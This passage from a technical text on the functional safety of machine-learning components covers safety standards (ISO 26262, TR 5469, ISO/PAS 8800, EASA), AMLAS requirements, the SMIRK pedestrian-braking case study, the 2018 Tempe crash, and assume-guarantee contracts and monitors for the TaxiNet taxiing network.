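The elements must also be independent, which is a stronger condition than freedom from interference. In *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, the consultancy exida divides dependent failures into cascading failures and common-cause failures, in which one event disables several elements. Freedom from interference excludes only cascading failures, but decomposition requires developers to deal with both kinds.

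Aviation has a similar practice, with five development assurance levels from A (strictest) to E. Fenn and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which a simple monitor gets level A and the complex function it watches gets level C. They note that this arrangement protects against wrong outputs, on the assumption that losing the function matters less. A complex function with no monitor or backup would have to meet the whole requirement itself, and they doubt that current machine learning could meet even a moderately demanding one.

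### Standards for AI in safety functions

The schemes above predate modern AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission addressed it in a technical report, TR 5469, published as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It classifies each application by what the AI does, which it calls the usage level:

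| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions (A1) or without them (A2) | A network that triggers an emergency stop (A1) |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, again with or without automated decisions by the resulting function | A tool that helps to write the code for the emergency stop |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The adviser on turbine maintenance that leads to more reactor shutdowns |
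| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model on a separate computer that sorts archived photographs |

The report separately places the AI technology in one of three classes. Developers can assess class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties. For class III, no sufficient set of methods is known.

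A change in architecture can change an AI component's usage level even when the model stays the same. In the robotic glovebox, a network that controls both the arm's movement and its power cutoff would be at level A1. If a conventional force limiter takes over the power cutoff, the network moves to level C. Better partitioning cannot move it to level D, because its errors still determine how often the limiter has to act.

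A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the requirements part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, as a new project in May 2024. The proposed scope of the guidance part, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, keeps the same three uses of AI. The examples part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

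ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in road vehicles and explicitly excludes nominal performance. If a pedestrian detector misses people in dark coats because its training data contained few of them, nothing has broken, so the problem falls outside that standard. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers such "output insufficiencies" as well as software errors and hardware faults in AI elements. Developers who follow it derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's, set requirements for the data, and maintain a safety argument after the car goes on sale. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard.

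### Coupling through data

Partitioning and integrity levels assume that engineers can tell which parts affect each other, but learned components can depend on each other in ways that no interface diagram shows. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described several such dependencies from their experience at Google. They summed up the basic problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a model blends all its inputs and a change to one can alter how it uses the rest.

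Suppose a model estimates distance from two sensors with equally large random errors. The best estimate gives each a weight of 0.5. The company then fits a cheaper second sensor whose typical error is twice as large, and retrains the model. The best weights are inversely proportional to the square of the typical error, so they become 0.8 and 0.2. If dirt later makes the first sensor wrong by 5 metres, the output will be wrong by 4 metres instead of 2.5. Any safety margin based on 2.5 metres is now too small, even though the company did not change the first sensor.

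One model can also be coupled to another. For example, a camera model might report distances 10% too short, and the team building the braking function might correct for this by dividing them by 0.9. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 40 metres away, the camera model reports it as 36 metres away, and the braking function correctly converts this back to 40.

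The camera team then releases a new model without the error. The braking function still divides by 0.9, so it treats a distance of 36 metres as 40 and starts braking 4 metres too late. The car hits the obstacle at about 23 kilometres per hour. Neither tests of the new model's accuracy nor tests of the braking function with the old model would reveal the problem. Sculley and colleagues warn that such corrections can leave a team unable to improve any single model without making the whole system worse. The same problem can arise without a deliberate correction if the downstream part is a model trained on the upstream model's outputs.

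This weakens one advantage of splitting the AI. Engineers can replace one model at a time, but they may have to retest the whole chain after each replacement. Shared preprocessing causes a related problem. If the refuelling network and a second network that checks it both receive images from the same resizing step, a mistake in that step can cause errors in both.

Partitioning does help with what Sculley and colleagues call undeclared consumers, other systems that start using a model's output without its developers' knowledge. In Rushby's scheme, one partition can send data to another only if the system's specification authorises it. Anyone who wants to feed the aircraft detector's confidence score into a new function in another partition must therefore get that authorised in the specification first.

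In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) attribute the difficulty of holding a machine-learning module to a strict boundary through formal requirements to the fact that engineers choose machine learning when they cannot write the desired behaviour as explicit logic and have to rely on data. Sculley and colleagues worked mainly on commercial online systems and draw on experience more than measurement, so it is unclear how often this coupling causes trouble in safety-critical equipment.

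### Where to put the boundary

A good place for the boundary is where people can say what the data crossing it means. For example, a reviewer can check a box around the receiving aircraft, given in pixels of the original image, against the picture. Engineers could also put the boundary between two halves of a neural network, but the list of 512 numbers passed there usually has no meaning that a reviewer could check. A network trained as a single whole may have no natural place for a boundary inside it.

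The meaning should include how long the value remains usable. Rushby recommends computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's proposal that the sender attach an expiry time. If an engine's oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, an accurate reading remains usable for half a second. The sender can calculate the expiry time better than the receiver can, because the calculation requires knowledge of the sensor and the engine.

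Engineers should also be able to measure whether the output is right. For boxes, a common measure is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the area they cover together. If both are 100 pixels square and the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the result is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. De Cacqueray and colleagues base their module's performance requirement on this measure. An output such as "the scene is dangerous" is much harder to score, because two competent people may disagree about it.

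The parts on either side of the boundary should share as little as possible. Besides processors, memory and communication lines, an AI component may share sensors, preprocessing code and training data with the rest of the system. Where sharing is unavoidable, a list of what is shared at least helps engineers know where to look for a fault that could cross the boundary.

A boundary can be badly placed even when the components on either side share few parts, as older federated aircraft showed. The autothrottle and the autopilot had separate computers, but thrust and pitch both affect an aircraft's speed and its flight path. Rushby quotes an account of how the autothrottle's speed control and the autopilot's flight-path control repeatedly disturbed each other, especially in turbulence. On older Boeing 747s, the remedy was to switch the autopilot to a mode that only held altitude. Rushby attributes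 the division largely to historical accident and argues that it made the controls harder for pilots to understand. Designers can make the same mistake with an AI component if they base its boundary on how the hardware or the project teams are divided, and so separate decisions whose physical effects interact.

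## Writing requirements for the AI component

Once engineers have drawn a boundary around the AI component and know which signals cross it, they still have to write down what the component must deliver, how well and under which conditions. These requirements have to come from the needs of the whole system, because nobody can judge whether 95% accuracy is safe without knowing what the system does in the other 5% of cases.

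### From a hazard to a set of images

The University of York's AMLAS method gives engineers a path from a hazard to the data that trains the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which adds evidence to the component's safety case. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the path could run as follows:

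1. Hazard: the car hits someone on the crossing because it did not detect them.
2. System requirement: the car stops before the crossing if anyone is on it or about to step onto it.
3. Requirement for the AI component: when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component identifies pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct positions.
4. Measurable requirements: the component locates each person to within 5 pixels in every image and detects people with an accuracy of at least 93%, whatever their pose.
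5. Data requirements: the training images cover every kind of light in which the car will drive, and the camera that took them sat about where the car's own camera sits.

The first two steps belong to the safety analysis of the whole car, and AMLAS takes their results as given. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the other three with similar examples.

The requirement in step 3 doesn't mention a neural network or an accuracy score, so it could also apply to a human lookout. How strict the requirement needs to be depends on the architecture. If a conventional radar can also stop the car, the requirement for the AI component can be less strict. Having a person check the component's output may also justify a less strict requirement, but Hawkins and colleagues warn engineers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

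Step 4 translates the job into quantities that a tester can measure on a model. Nobody can measure risk on a model directly, and a convenient measure such as accuracy can hide it. Suppose two models each misread one 40 mph sign in 100, the first as 30 and the second as 70. They have the same accuracy, but only the second model's error makes the car speed.

Step 5 of AMLAS requires data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure as an example of poor balance, because 93.6% of its training data came from men. The labels must also be accurate. If a component must place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, labellers need a rule for which part of the body marks that position. Otherwise, one labeller might mark the middle of the body and another the foot nearest the road, and their labels could differ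 by 30 cm, which is most of the tolerance.

Engineers also have to check that the requirements are right. Hawkins and colleagues suggest expert review, or a simulation in which an imaginary component meets the requirements exactly. If the simulated car still hits people, the requirements are wrong, and training the AI component will not fix them.

### Six kinds of requirement

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a complete AI component. SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes a car for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than 4 seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject absurd results such as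 a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The requirements for SMIRK's AI component cover six different matters:

| Kind of requirement | Question it answers | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What must the component do? | Identify pedestrians when the radar gives less than 4 seconds to a collision |
| Performance | How well? | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
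| Robustness | Despite which variations? | Identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance |
| Operating domain | Under which conditions? | A single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian |
| Data | What must the model learn from? | Images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres |
| Behaviour outside the domain | What if the conditions do not hold? | Reject input that does not resemble the training data |

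A component can meet one kind of requirement and fail another. If 5% of pedestrians are children, a component that misses every child but detects everyone else is still 95% accurate. It meets a performance requirement of 93%, so a robustness requirement is needed to rule it out.

The other requirements apply only within the operating domain. The claims made for SMIRK do not cover night driving or people who are sitting or lying on the road. A narrow domain makes a safety case easier to write, but another part of the system must then keep the car inside the domain or handle what happens outside it.

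Borg and colleagues also had to balance the risk of missing a pedestrian against the risk of braking hard for nothing, which they call ghost braking. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. They therefore limited false detections to 0.1% of images, much stricter than the 7% limit for missed pedestrians.

### How early the component must see a pedestrian

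Some requirements follow from physics. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres every second. Suppose that the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act after the system decides to stop, and that the car then slows at 7 m/s². The distance it needs is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ 14 ≈ 21 metres

To avoid ghost braking, the designers might also make the system wait until the component has detected the pedestrian in five images in a row. At 10 images per second, that takes another half a second, during which the vehicle travels 7 metres. The component must therefore first detect the pedestrian by the time they are about 28 metres away.

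Suppose the component instead misses five images in a row from that point. The car is then 21 metres away when the component first detects the pedestrian and 14 metres away when the system decides to brake. The brakes act only over the last 7 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

If the component misses a pedestrian because their dark coat blends into a hedge, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later, since the coat and the hedge are still there. So if it misses pedestrians in 10% of images, the chance of five misses in a row is higher than 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, the figure for independent misses.

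Suppose 1 pedestrian in 50 is hard to see in this way, and the component misses them in 90% of images but misses everyone else in about 8.4%. The average miss rate is still 10%. The chance of five misses in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for a pedestrian who is hard to see. Across all pedestrians, it is about 1.2%, or 1 in 85, which is more than 1,000 times the first estimate.

A requirement for the car's whole approach to a pedestrian is therefore safer than one for a single image. For example, the component might have to detect the pedestrian in five images in a row before the car is within 21 metres, in at least 999 approaches out of 1,000. Testers would need about 3,000 approaches without a failure to support that claim with 95% confidence. A 10% miss rate per image takes much less testing to verify, but it puts almost no limit on the chance of a collision.

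### What the tests of SMIRK found

SMIRK, for example, requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on about 209,000 simulated images that the developers had set aside.

| Requirement | Detection network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
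| Miss at most 7% within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the anomaly detector meets every requirement, but it meets the last one only under the looser limit used in the test. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, whereas the test allowed 3%, and the component failed on 2.3%. An assessor can find this discrepancy only because the requirement and the results are both public and numerical.

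The misses also clustered. With the anomaly detector, the component missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more, but the actual share was about six times as high. For the detection network alone, the share was about 70 times what independence would give. A likely cause is that some pedestrians were only partly in the image. The network missed 16% of pedestrians at the edge of the image, and a person who is partly outside one image is usually still partly outside the next.

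The anomaly detector did its main job of rejecting all the boxes and pyramids that the network had mistaken for people. But it also rejected nearly 2,800 images in which the network had correctly found a pedestrian. More than 90% of these showed the same figure, a construction worker, who was the only man in the verification data. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The component was supposed to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance and also to reject anything unlike its training data. These two requirements conflict when a pedestrian wears unfamiliar clothes. Data requirements that covered a wider range of clothing could have eased the conflict for this figure, but it would recur with any outfit unlike those in the training data.

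In tests of the whole system, SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 planned pedestrian scenarios, but the car hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. With the braking figures used above, a car at that speed needs about 26 metres to stop, even if the pedestrian stands still. The AI component met its requirement, so the fix has to be made elsewhere, for instance by lowering the speed limit in the operating domain.

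One weakness of SMIRK is where its targets came from. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in AMLAS and then checked in simulation that it worked for their system. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents. The simulated world also contained only eight human figures, and almost nothing in the background changed except the clouds. The results are therefore weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform on real roads, and Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. SMIRK is still valuable as a worked example of the method, because few developers publish a safety case that outsiders can check in this much detail.

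### Two operating domains in aviation

SMIRK has a single operating domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to define an "operational domain" for the whole system and a separate "operational design domain" for the AI part, because the two face different conditions. A pilot has to deal with weather and other aircraft, whereas a neural network inside the avionics receives only numbers that other equipment has already processed. The car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole system, which can cause confusion.

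EASA leaves developers to choose how to define these domains. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposed a method and applied it to a research system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. Existing designs of this type look up their advice in precalculated tables, which are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. The research system uses neural networks to compress the tables. Werner and colleagues proceed in four steps:

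1. The concept of operations describes who uses the system and how. Here, the system gives pilots last-resort advice to climb, descend or turn. The pilots first decide whether the manoeuvre is safe and then carry it out.
2. The operating domain of the system lists the conditions under which it must work. They include altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, speeds up to 600 knots and aircraft that broadcast their positions. They exclude bad weather.
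3. A breakdown of the system's functions shows which of them use AI. Only the choice of advice does, and one network handles vertical advice while another handles horizontal advice.
4. Each network then gets its own operating domain, in terms of the data that reaches it.

In the last step, some conditions disappear and others change form. The vertical network doesn't need the aircraft's altitude, only its height above or below the other aircraft. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so the gap between them can close at up to 10,000 feet per minute. The network's look-ahead time is at most 60 seconds, so its domain has to cover height differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction. Engineers can use that range to plan the training data and to check inputs in flight.

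The table for each network also has columns for the source of each value and its distribution, meaning how often different values occur. The distribution matters because a network trained mostly on aircraft in level flight may perform well on average but badly in steep descents. Werner and colleagues could fill in this column only for values that never change, because the other distributions depend on data that developers haven't collected yet.

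A specification's level of detail affects which gaps a reviewer can see. An earlier specification for a comparable system listed six conditions, whereas the domain for the horizontal network lists 16. The earlier specification did not mention the type of aircraft, so the data could have included helicopters without breaking any rule. A longer list can still be incomplete. Werner and colleagues follow the convention that a condition missing from the table has no effect on the system, but add that developers have to verify this assumption.

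Two entries in the networks' domains are hard to accept for a real aircraft. Werner and colleagues assume that the pilot reacts in 0 seconds, in line with earlier research, and that satellite positions contain no error. Taken literally, the first assumption excludes every flight with a human pilot. It also contradicts the concept of operations, in which the pilot stops to consider the advice. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and the gap is closing at 10,000 feet per minute, the gap shrinks by about 830 feet before the pilot acts. An advantage of the method is that it lists these assumptions in a table, where a reviewer can challenge them.

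The table format also cannot represent conditions that depend on each other. Suppose aircraft stay below 250 knots under one set of flight rules but reach 600 knots under another. The table can only list a single speed range, 0 to 600 knots, for both. Developers would then collect data for situations that never occur, and a monitor based on the table would accept those situations.

### The status of the European rules

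The aviation rules on AI are still proposals. EASA published NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment", on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are general, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring them into the regulations for each area of aviation.

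EASA develops its technical ideas in a separate Concept Paper. Werner and colleagues used the previous issue, which covered AI that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03 and took comments until 12 August. Issue 03 adds "advanced automation", where the human user may be elsewhere or absent during the operation, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue.

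Industry bodies are writing the matching standard, which the European organisation EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and the US-based SAE as ARP6983. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues expected the first editions of both that year. The certification process that developers prepare for by following the scheme will not exist until the rules and the standard are final.

### A fire detector in a new room

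Requirements should be written for a particular use of a model, not for the model itself. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the hypothetical example of a fire detector that is moved from an auxiliary building with no safety role to a room full of safety equipment. Its requirements would change even if the two locations looked exactly alike.

Suppose that each room has a fire once in 20 years, and that the model misses 1 fire in 10. In the auxiliary building, this means one undetected fire in 200 years, which the operator may accept. In the safety room, the operator might allow only one in 10,000 years, so the model may miss at most 1 fire in 500. The same model would miss fires there 50 times as often as the requirement allows.

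The other requirements also have to be revised for the safety room. The model may have a few minutes to raise the alarm in the auxiliary building, but in the safety room the deadline depends on how long a burning cable takes to damage the equipment next to it. The original data may show mostly open flames, but the new data must include slow, smoky cable fires if those are the main danger in the safety room. A false alarm also does more harm if it makes operators shut down equipment that protects the reactor.

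The three regulators also point out that developers who build AI for a use without safety significance may not have worked to the standards that safety equipment requires. The operator can write new requirements and run new tests, but cannot supervise the original development after the fact. Similarly, the regulators note that a model that inspects one type of metal weld may not work on another type in another environment. Such a model comes with useful evidence, but the operator has to decide which parts still apply, as with any revalidation after a change.

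### Can anyone specify a pedestrian?

The discussion so far depends on engineers being able to say what they want the component to do, which they can't for many of the jobs they give to AI. For example, a pedestrian is a person on foot, but it is unclear how to apply that definition to someone in a wheelchair, on a scooter or under a large umbrella.

Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they call a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they write in the requirements. They consider it very hard to write even a credible set of concrete requirements for an open environment such as a public road, let alone a complete one. Some developers see the gap as an advantage, because the examples in the data take the place of a specification. Hawkins and colleagues regard it as a serious difficulty for rare events, because the data contains few examples of the situations that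 matter most.

The gap also includes judgements that people make without noticing. A driver who sees a child near the kerb decides on the spot how much to slow down. If a machine makes that decision, its designers have to decide in advance how much risk is tolerable.

One reply is that an incomplete specification can still be useful. Salay and Czarnecki (2019), in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications*, argue that engineers can usually state some properties of the right answer even if they can't define it fully. SMIRK's rule that pedestrians do not fly is one such property. Others might be that a person does not vanish between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, or that a mirror image of a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. A tester can check the mirror rule on millions of images without labelling them. Partial specifications can prove that an answer is wrong, but an answer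 that meets them may still be wrong. For example, a component that never detects anyone satisfies the mirror rule, so engineers still need performance requirements and labelled data.

Another reply uses human vision as the standard. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the component's either. They showed altered images to about 2,000 people to find out how much of each type of change, such as blur or added brightness, people could tolerate. This gives testers a limit for each type without having to define the object in the picture. The researchers tested 13 image recognition models this way and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

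Human performance can also help set the target. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the permitted error rates for cancer screening from X-rays should take account of how well human experts do the same task. But experts disagree, and their disagreements affect the labels. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model for eye images made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. The human standard is also of little use for radar data, which people can't read by eye, and it doesn't show whether human performance is good enough for the system.

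These replies only partly close the gap, but they reduce how much of the job relies on examples alone and let engineers write requirements for the properties most closely linked to harm. For emergency braking, whether an object is solid, large and in the car's path may matter more than whether it is a pedestrian.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

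The car was travelling at about 70 km/h when its sensors first registered her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. With the braking figures used for the pedestrian example, a car needs about 37 metres to stop from that speed, a distance it would cover in 1.9 seconds without braking. Confirmation adds half a second, for a total of 2.4 seconds. The car would therefore have met a requirement on detection distance alone with more than 3 seconds to spare.

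The NTSB found that the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was. The system labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or moving along the road, although its measurements showed her crossing it.

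The system detected that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before the impact. The designers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because they were worried about false alarms. During the delay, the system checked the danger and the human operator could take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because it was designed to brake fully only when that could still prevent a collision. The car hit her at about 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the system detected the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 25 km/h.

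The omission of people crossing outside a crosswalk only partly supports the objection about specifications. "Pedestrian" may be impossible to define, but such crossings are common, and an analysis that started from the hazard of hitting someone should have included them. Designers can also require the system to keep an object's history when its label changes without defining "pedestrian". They could have calculated, as in the braking example, that the one-second delay added 19 metres to the distance the car needed to stop.

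Better requirements for the perception software might not have prevented the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. Relying on the operator to compensate for the software's limitations was also a requirement, and Uber had done too little to make sure she could meet it.

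## Contracts that link the component to the whole system

A contract can record dependencies such as the Uber test car's reliance on an attentive operator. An assume-guarantee contract states what one part of a system may assume about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees about its outputs when that assumption holds. Engineers check each part against its own contract and then check that the contracts fit together.

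### How contracts fit together

To state this formally, treat a behaviour as a complete record of the signals at a part's interface over time. Let A be the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds, and G the set in which the guarantee holds. A part M satisfies the contract (A, G) if every behaviour of M that lies in A also lies in G:

M ∩ A ⊆ G

If the assumption fails, the contract requires nothing of the part.

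Suppose a two-part system steers an aircraft along the painted centreline of a taxiway. The aircraft starts on the line and is safe as long as it stays within 8 metres of it.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and neural network | The centreline is visible | Each position estimate is within 1 metre of the truth |
| Steering | Each position estimate is within 1 metre of the truth | The aircraft stays within 3 metres of the line |

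If the line is visible, the network's guarantee holds. That guarantee is the steering's assumption, so the aircraft stays within 3 metres of the line and is safe. In general, if each part keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, and the other parts or the environment meet each assumption, then all the guarantees hold, and so does any system property that follows from them. Compositional verification means proving something about a whole system from separate checks of its parts.

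If a new network can only guarantee estimates within 2 metres, engineers can see the mismatch before the aircraft moves. A contract could also have revealed that the braking function was correcting a 10% error in the camera model, because the team would have had to write down that the function relied on distances that were 10% too short.

The reasoning can fail when two parts rely on each other. Suppose the network learned mostly from pictures taken near the line, so its contract assumes that the aircraft stays within 3 metres of the line. Each part now assumes what the other guarantees. On its first picture, the network makes an error of 4 metres. The aircraft steers away from the line and, because the estimates stay wrong, leaves the taxiway. Neither part has broken its contract, because neither assumption held.

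The solution is to put the guarantees in order of time. The network must give an accurate estimate if the aircraft has been near the line so far. The steering must keep the aircraft near the line until the next picture if all estimates so far have been accurate. Since the aircraft starts on the line, the first estimate must be accurate, so the aircraft is still near the line for the second, and so on. With this ordering, the error of 4 metres breaks the network's contract. However, after one such error the contracts guarantee nothing about the rest of the journey.

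### What TaxiNet may get wrong

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

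In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked backwards from these two properties. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion but treated the network as unknown, so that its estimates could take any value. They then computed the weakest assumption about the estimates that keeps the modelled aircraft safe, meaning the one that forbids nothing unnecessarily. Any network that violates this assumption could therefore cause an error.

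Their smallest model divides the taxiway into three lanes (left, middle and right) and the heading into three directions (left, straight and right), so the network has nine possible answers. At each step, the controller tells the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. The method, which adapts a 2002 algorithm for conventional software, has four main steps:

1. Check that the aircraft stays safe when every estimate is correct. It does, so any remaining danger comes from wrong estimates.
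2. Allow every possible estimate, and mark the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
3. Work backwards to find the estimates that make such a state unavoidable.
4. Forbid those estimates. The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption.

The result depends on where the aircraft really is:

| True lane and heading | Safe commands | Permitted answers out of nine |
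|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight | Any | 9 |
| Middle, left | Straight or right | 6 |
| Right, straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Right, right | Left | 3 |

An aircraft that is in the right lane and heading right has to turn left. The controller turns left if the network reports this position and heading correctly, but also if it wrongly reports "middle lane, heading right" or "right lane, heading straight". An ordinary accuracy score would count both wrong answers as errors, although they are harmless here. Boeing's engineers can therefore concentrate on harmful errors, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such rules to help write requirements for the network.

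Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, because the network is too large and no model covers every picture the camera might take. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead propose using the assumption as a monitor that would stop the aircraft when an estimate violates it. The aircraft's true position isn't available, so the monitor's only input is the sequence of estimates. It has seven states, one for each combination of lane and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. In effect, it starts from a known position and uses each command to calculate where the aircraft must be next.

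The monitor stays small in finer models. With 101 lateral positions and three headings, the network has 303 possible outputs, and the monitor has 301 states. Computing the monitor took 82 seconds on a laptop.

### From error rates to the risk of leaving the taxiway

A monitor that stops the aircraft too often is of little use, so engineers also need to know how often the network makes dangerous errors. A few months earlier, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) had replaced the camera and network with a probabilistic abstraction, a table that gives, for each true state, the probability of each possible estimate.

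They estimated the probabilities from 11,108 labelled images. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of these, and TaxiNet classified 4,748 of those correctly (67.5%), 2,139 as heading left (30.4%) and 148 as heading right (2.1%). A program called a probabilistic model checker then combined the table with the models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculated the chance of an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

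In the three-lane model, with the probabilities that Păsăreanu and colleagues list, an aircraft heading straight in the middle lane has a 29% chance of getting an estimate that makes it turn right. It then has to turn left, but there is a 26% chance that the next estimate causes a different command. The chance of both errors is 0.29 × 0.26, or nearly 8%. Together, they would make the aircraft leave the taxiway or turn too far if it had no monitor to stop it.

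This is far worse than anyone would accept, but it is not a prediction for a real aircraft, because a single turn moves the modelled aircraft across a third of the taxiway and the calculation treats errors in successive images as independent. The model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft never becomes unsafe when the monitor is in use. It also showed that the chance of the monitor stopping the aircraft approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

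Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried checking the network's internal values and rejecting images that resemble earlier failures. The check accepted 82.1% of the images, and the share of headings that the network classified correctly rose from 70% to 76%. The system takes another picture after each rejection and gives up after ten in a row. The model treats each picture's result as independent of the last, but successive pictures tend to fail together, as with the pedestrian in the dark coat, so the model probably underestimates how often the system gives up.

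The table is only an estimate from a limited number of images. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the risk, but could not go beyond four steps within the two-hour time limit.

### Guarantees that hold only most of the time

The composition rule requires a part to keep its guarantee every time its assumption holds, and a network that is right 99.99% of the time doesn't meet that requirement. Engineers can still combine such parts by adding up each contract's probability of failure. The sum is an upper limit on the probability that the system property fails, whether or not the failures are independent.

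The limit grows quickly with the number of occasions. If a network breaks its contract on one image in 10,000 and processes 10 images a second, a five-minute taxi involves 3,000 images, so the upper limit is 30%. A contract that forbids only dangerous sequences of estimates gives a more useful figure. In the three-lane model, for example, one wrong estimate in the middle of the taxiway does no harm if the next one is good enough.

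Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, extended this work to longer journeys by dividing them into stretches. Suppose that, from a certain range of starting conditions, each stretch has a probability of at most ε of ending in an error, and that an aircraft that gets through it is again within that range. The probability of an error over k stretches is then at most:

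1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With a 1% risk per stretch, the limit for ten stretches is 9.6%. If the conditions hold for several types of stretch, such as bright and dark ones, the limit applies in whatever order they occur. The requirement to return to the starting range serves the same purpose as the time order in the circular example.

### Error rates from the wrong images

These calculations assume that the test images represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Watson and colleagues tested this by dividing TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each. In this calculation, the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading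 straight.

| Light in the first and second stretch | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
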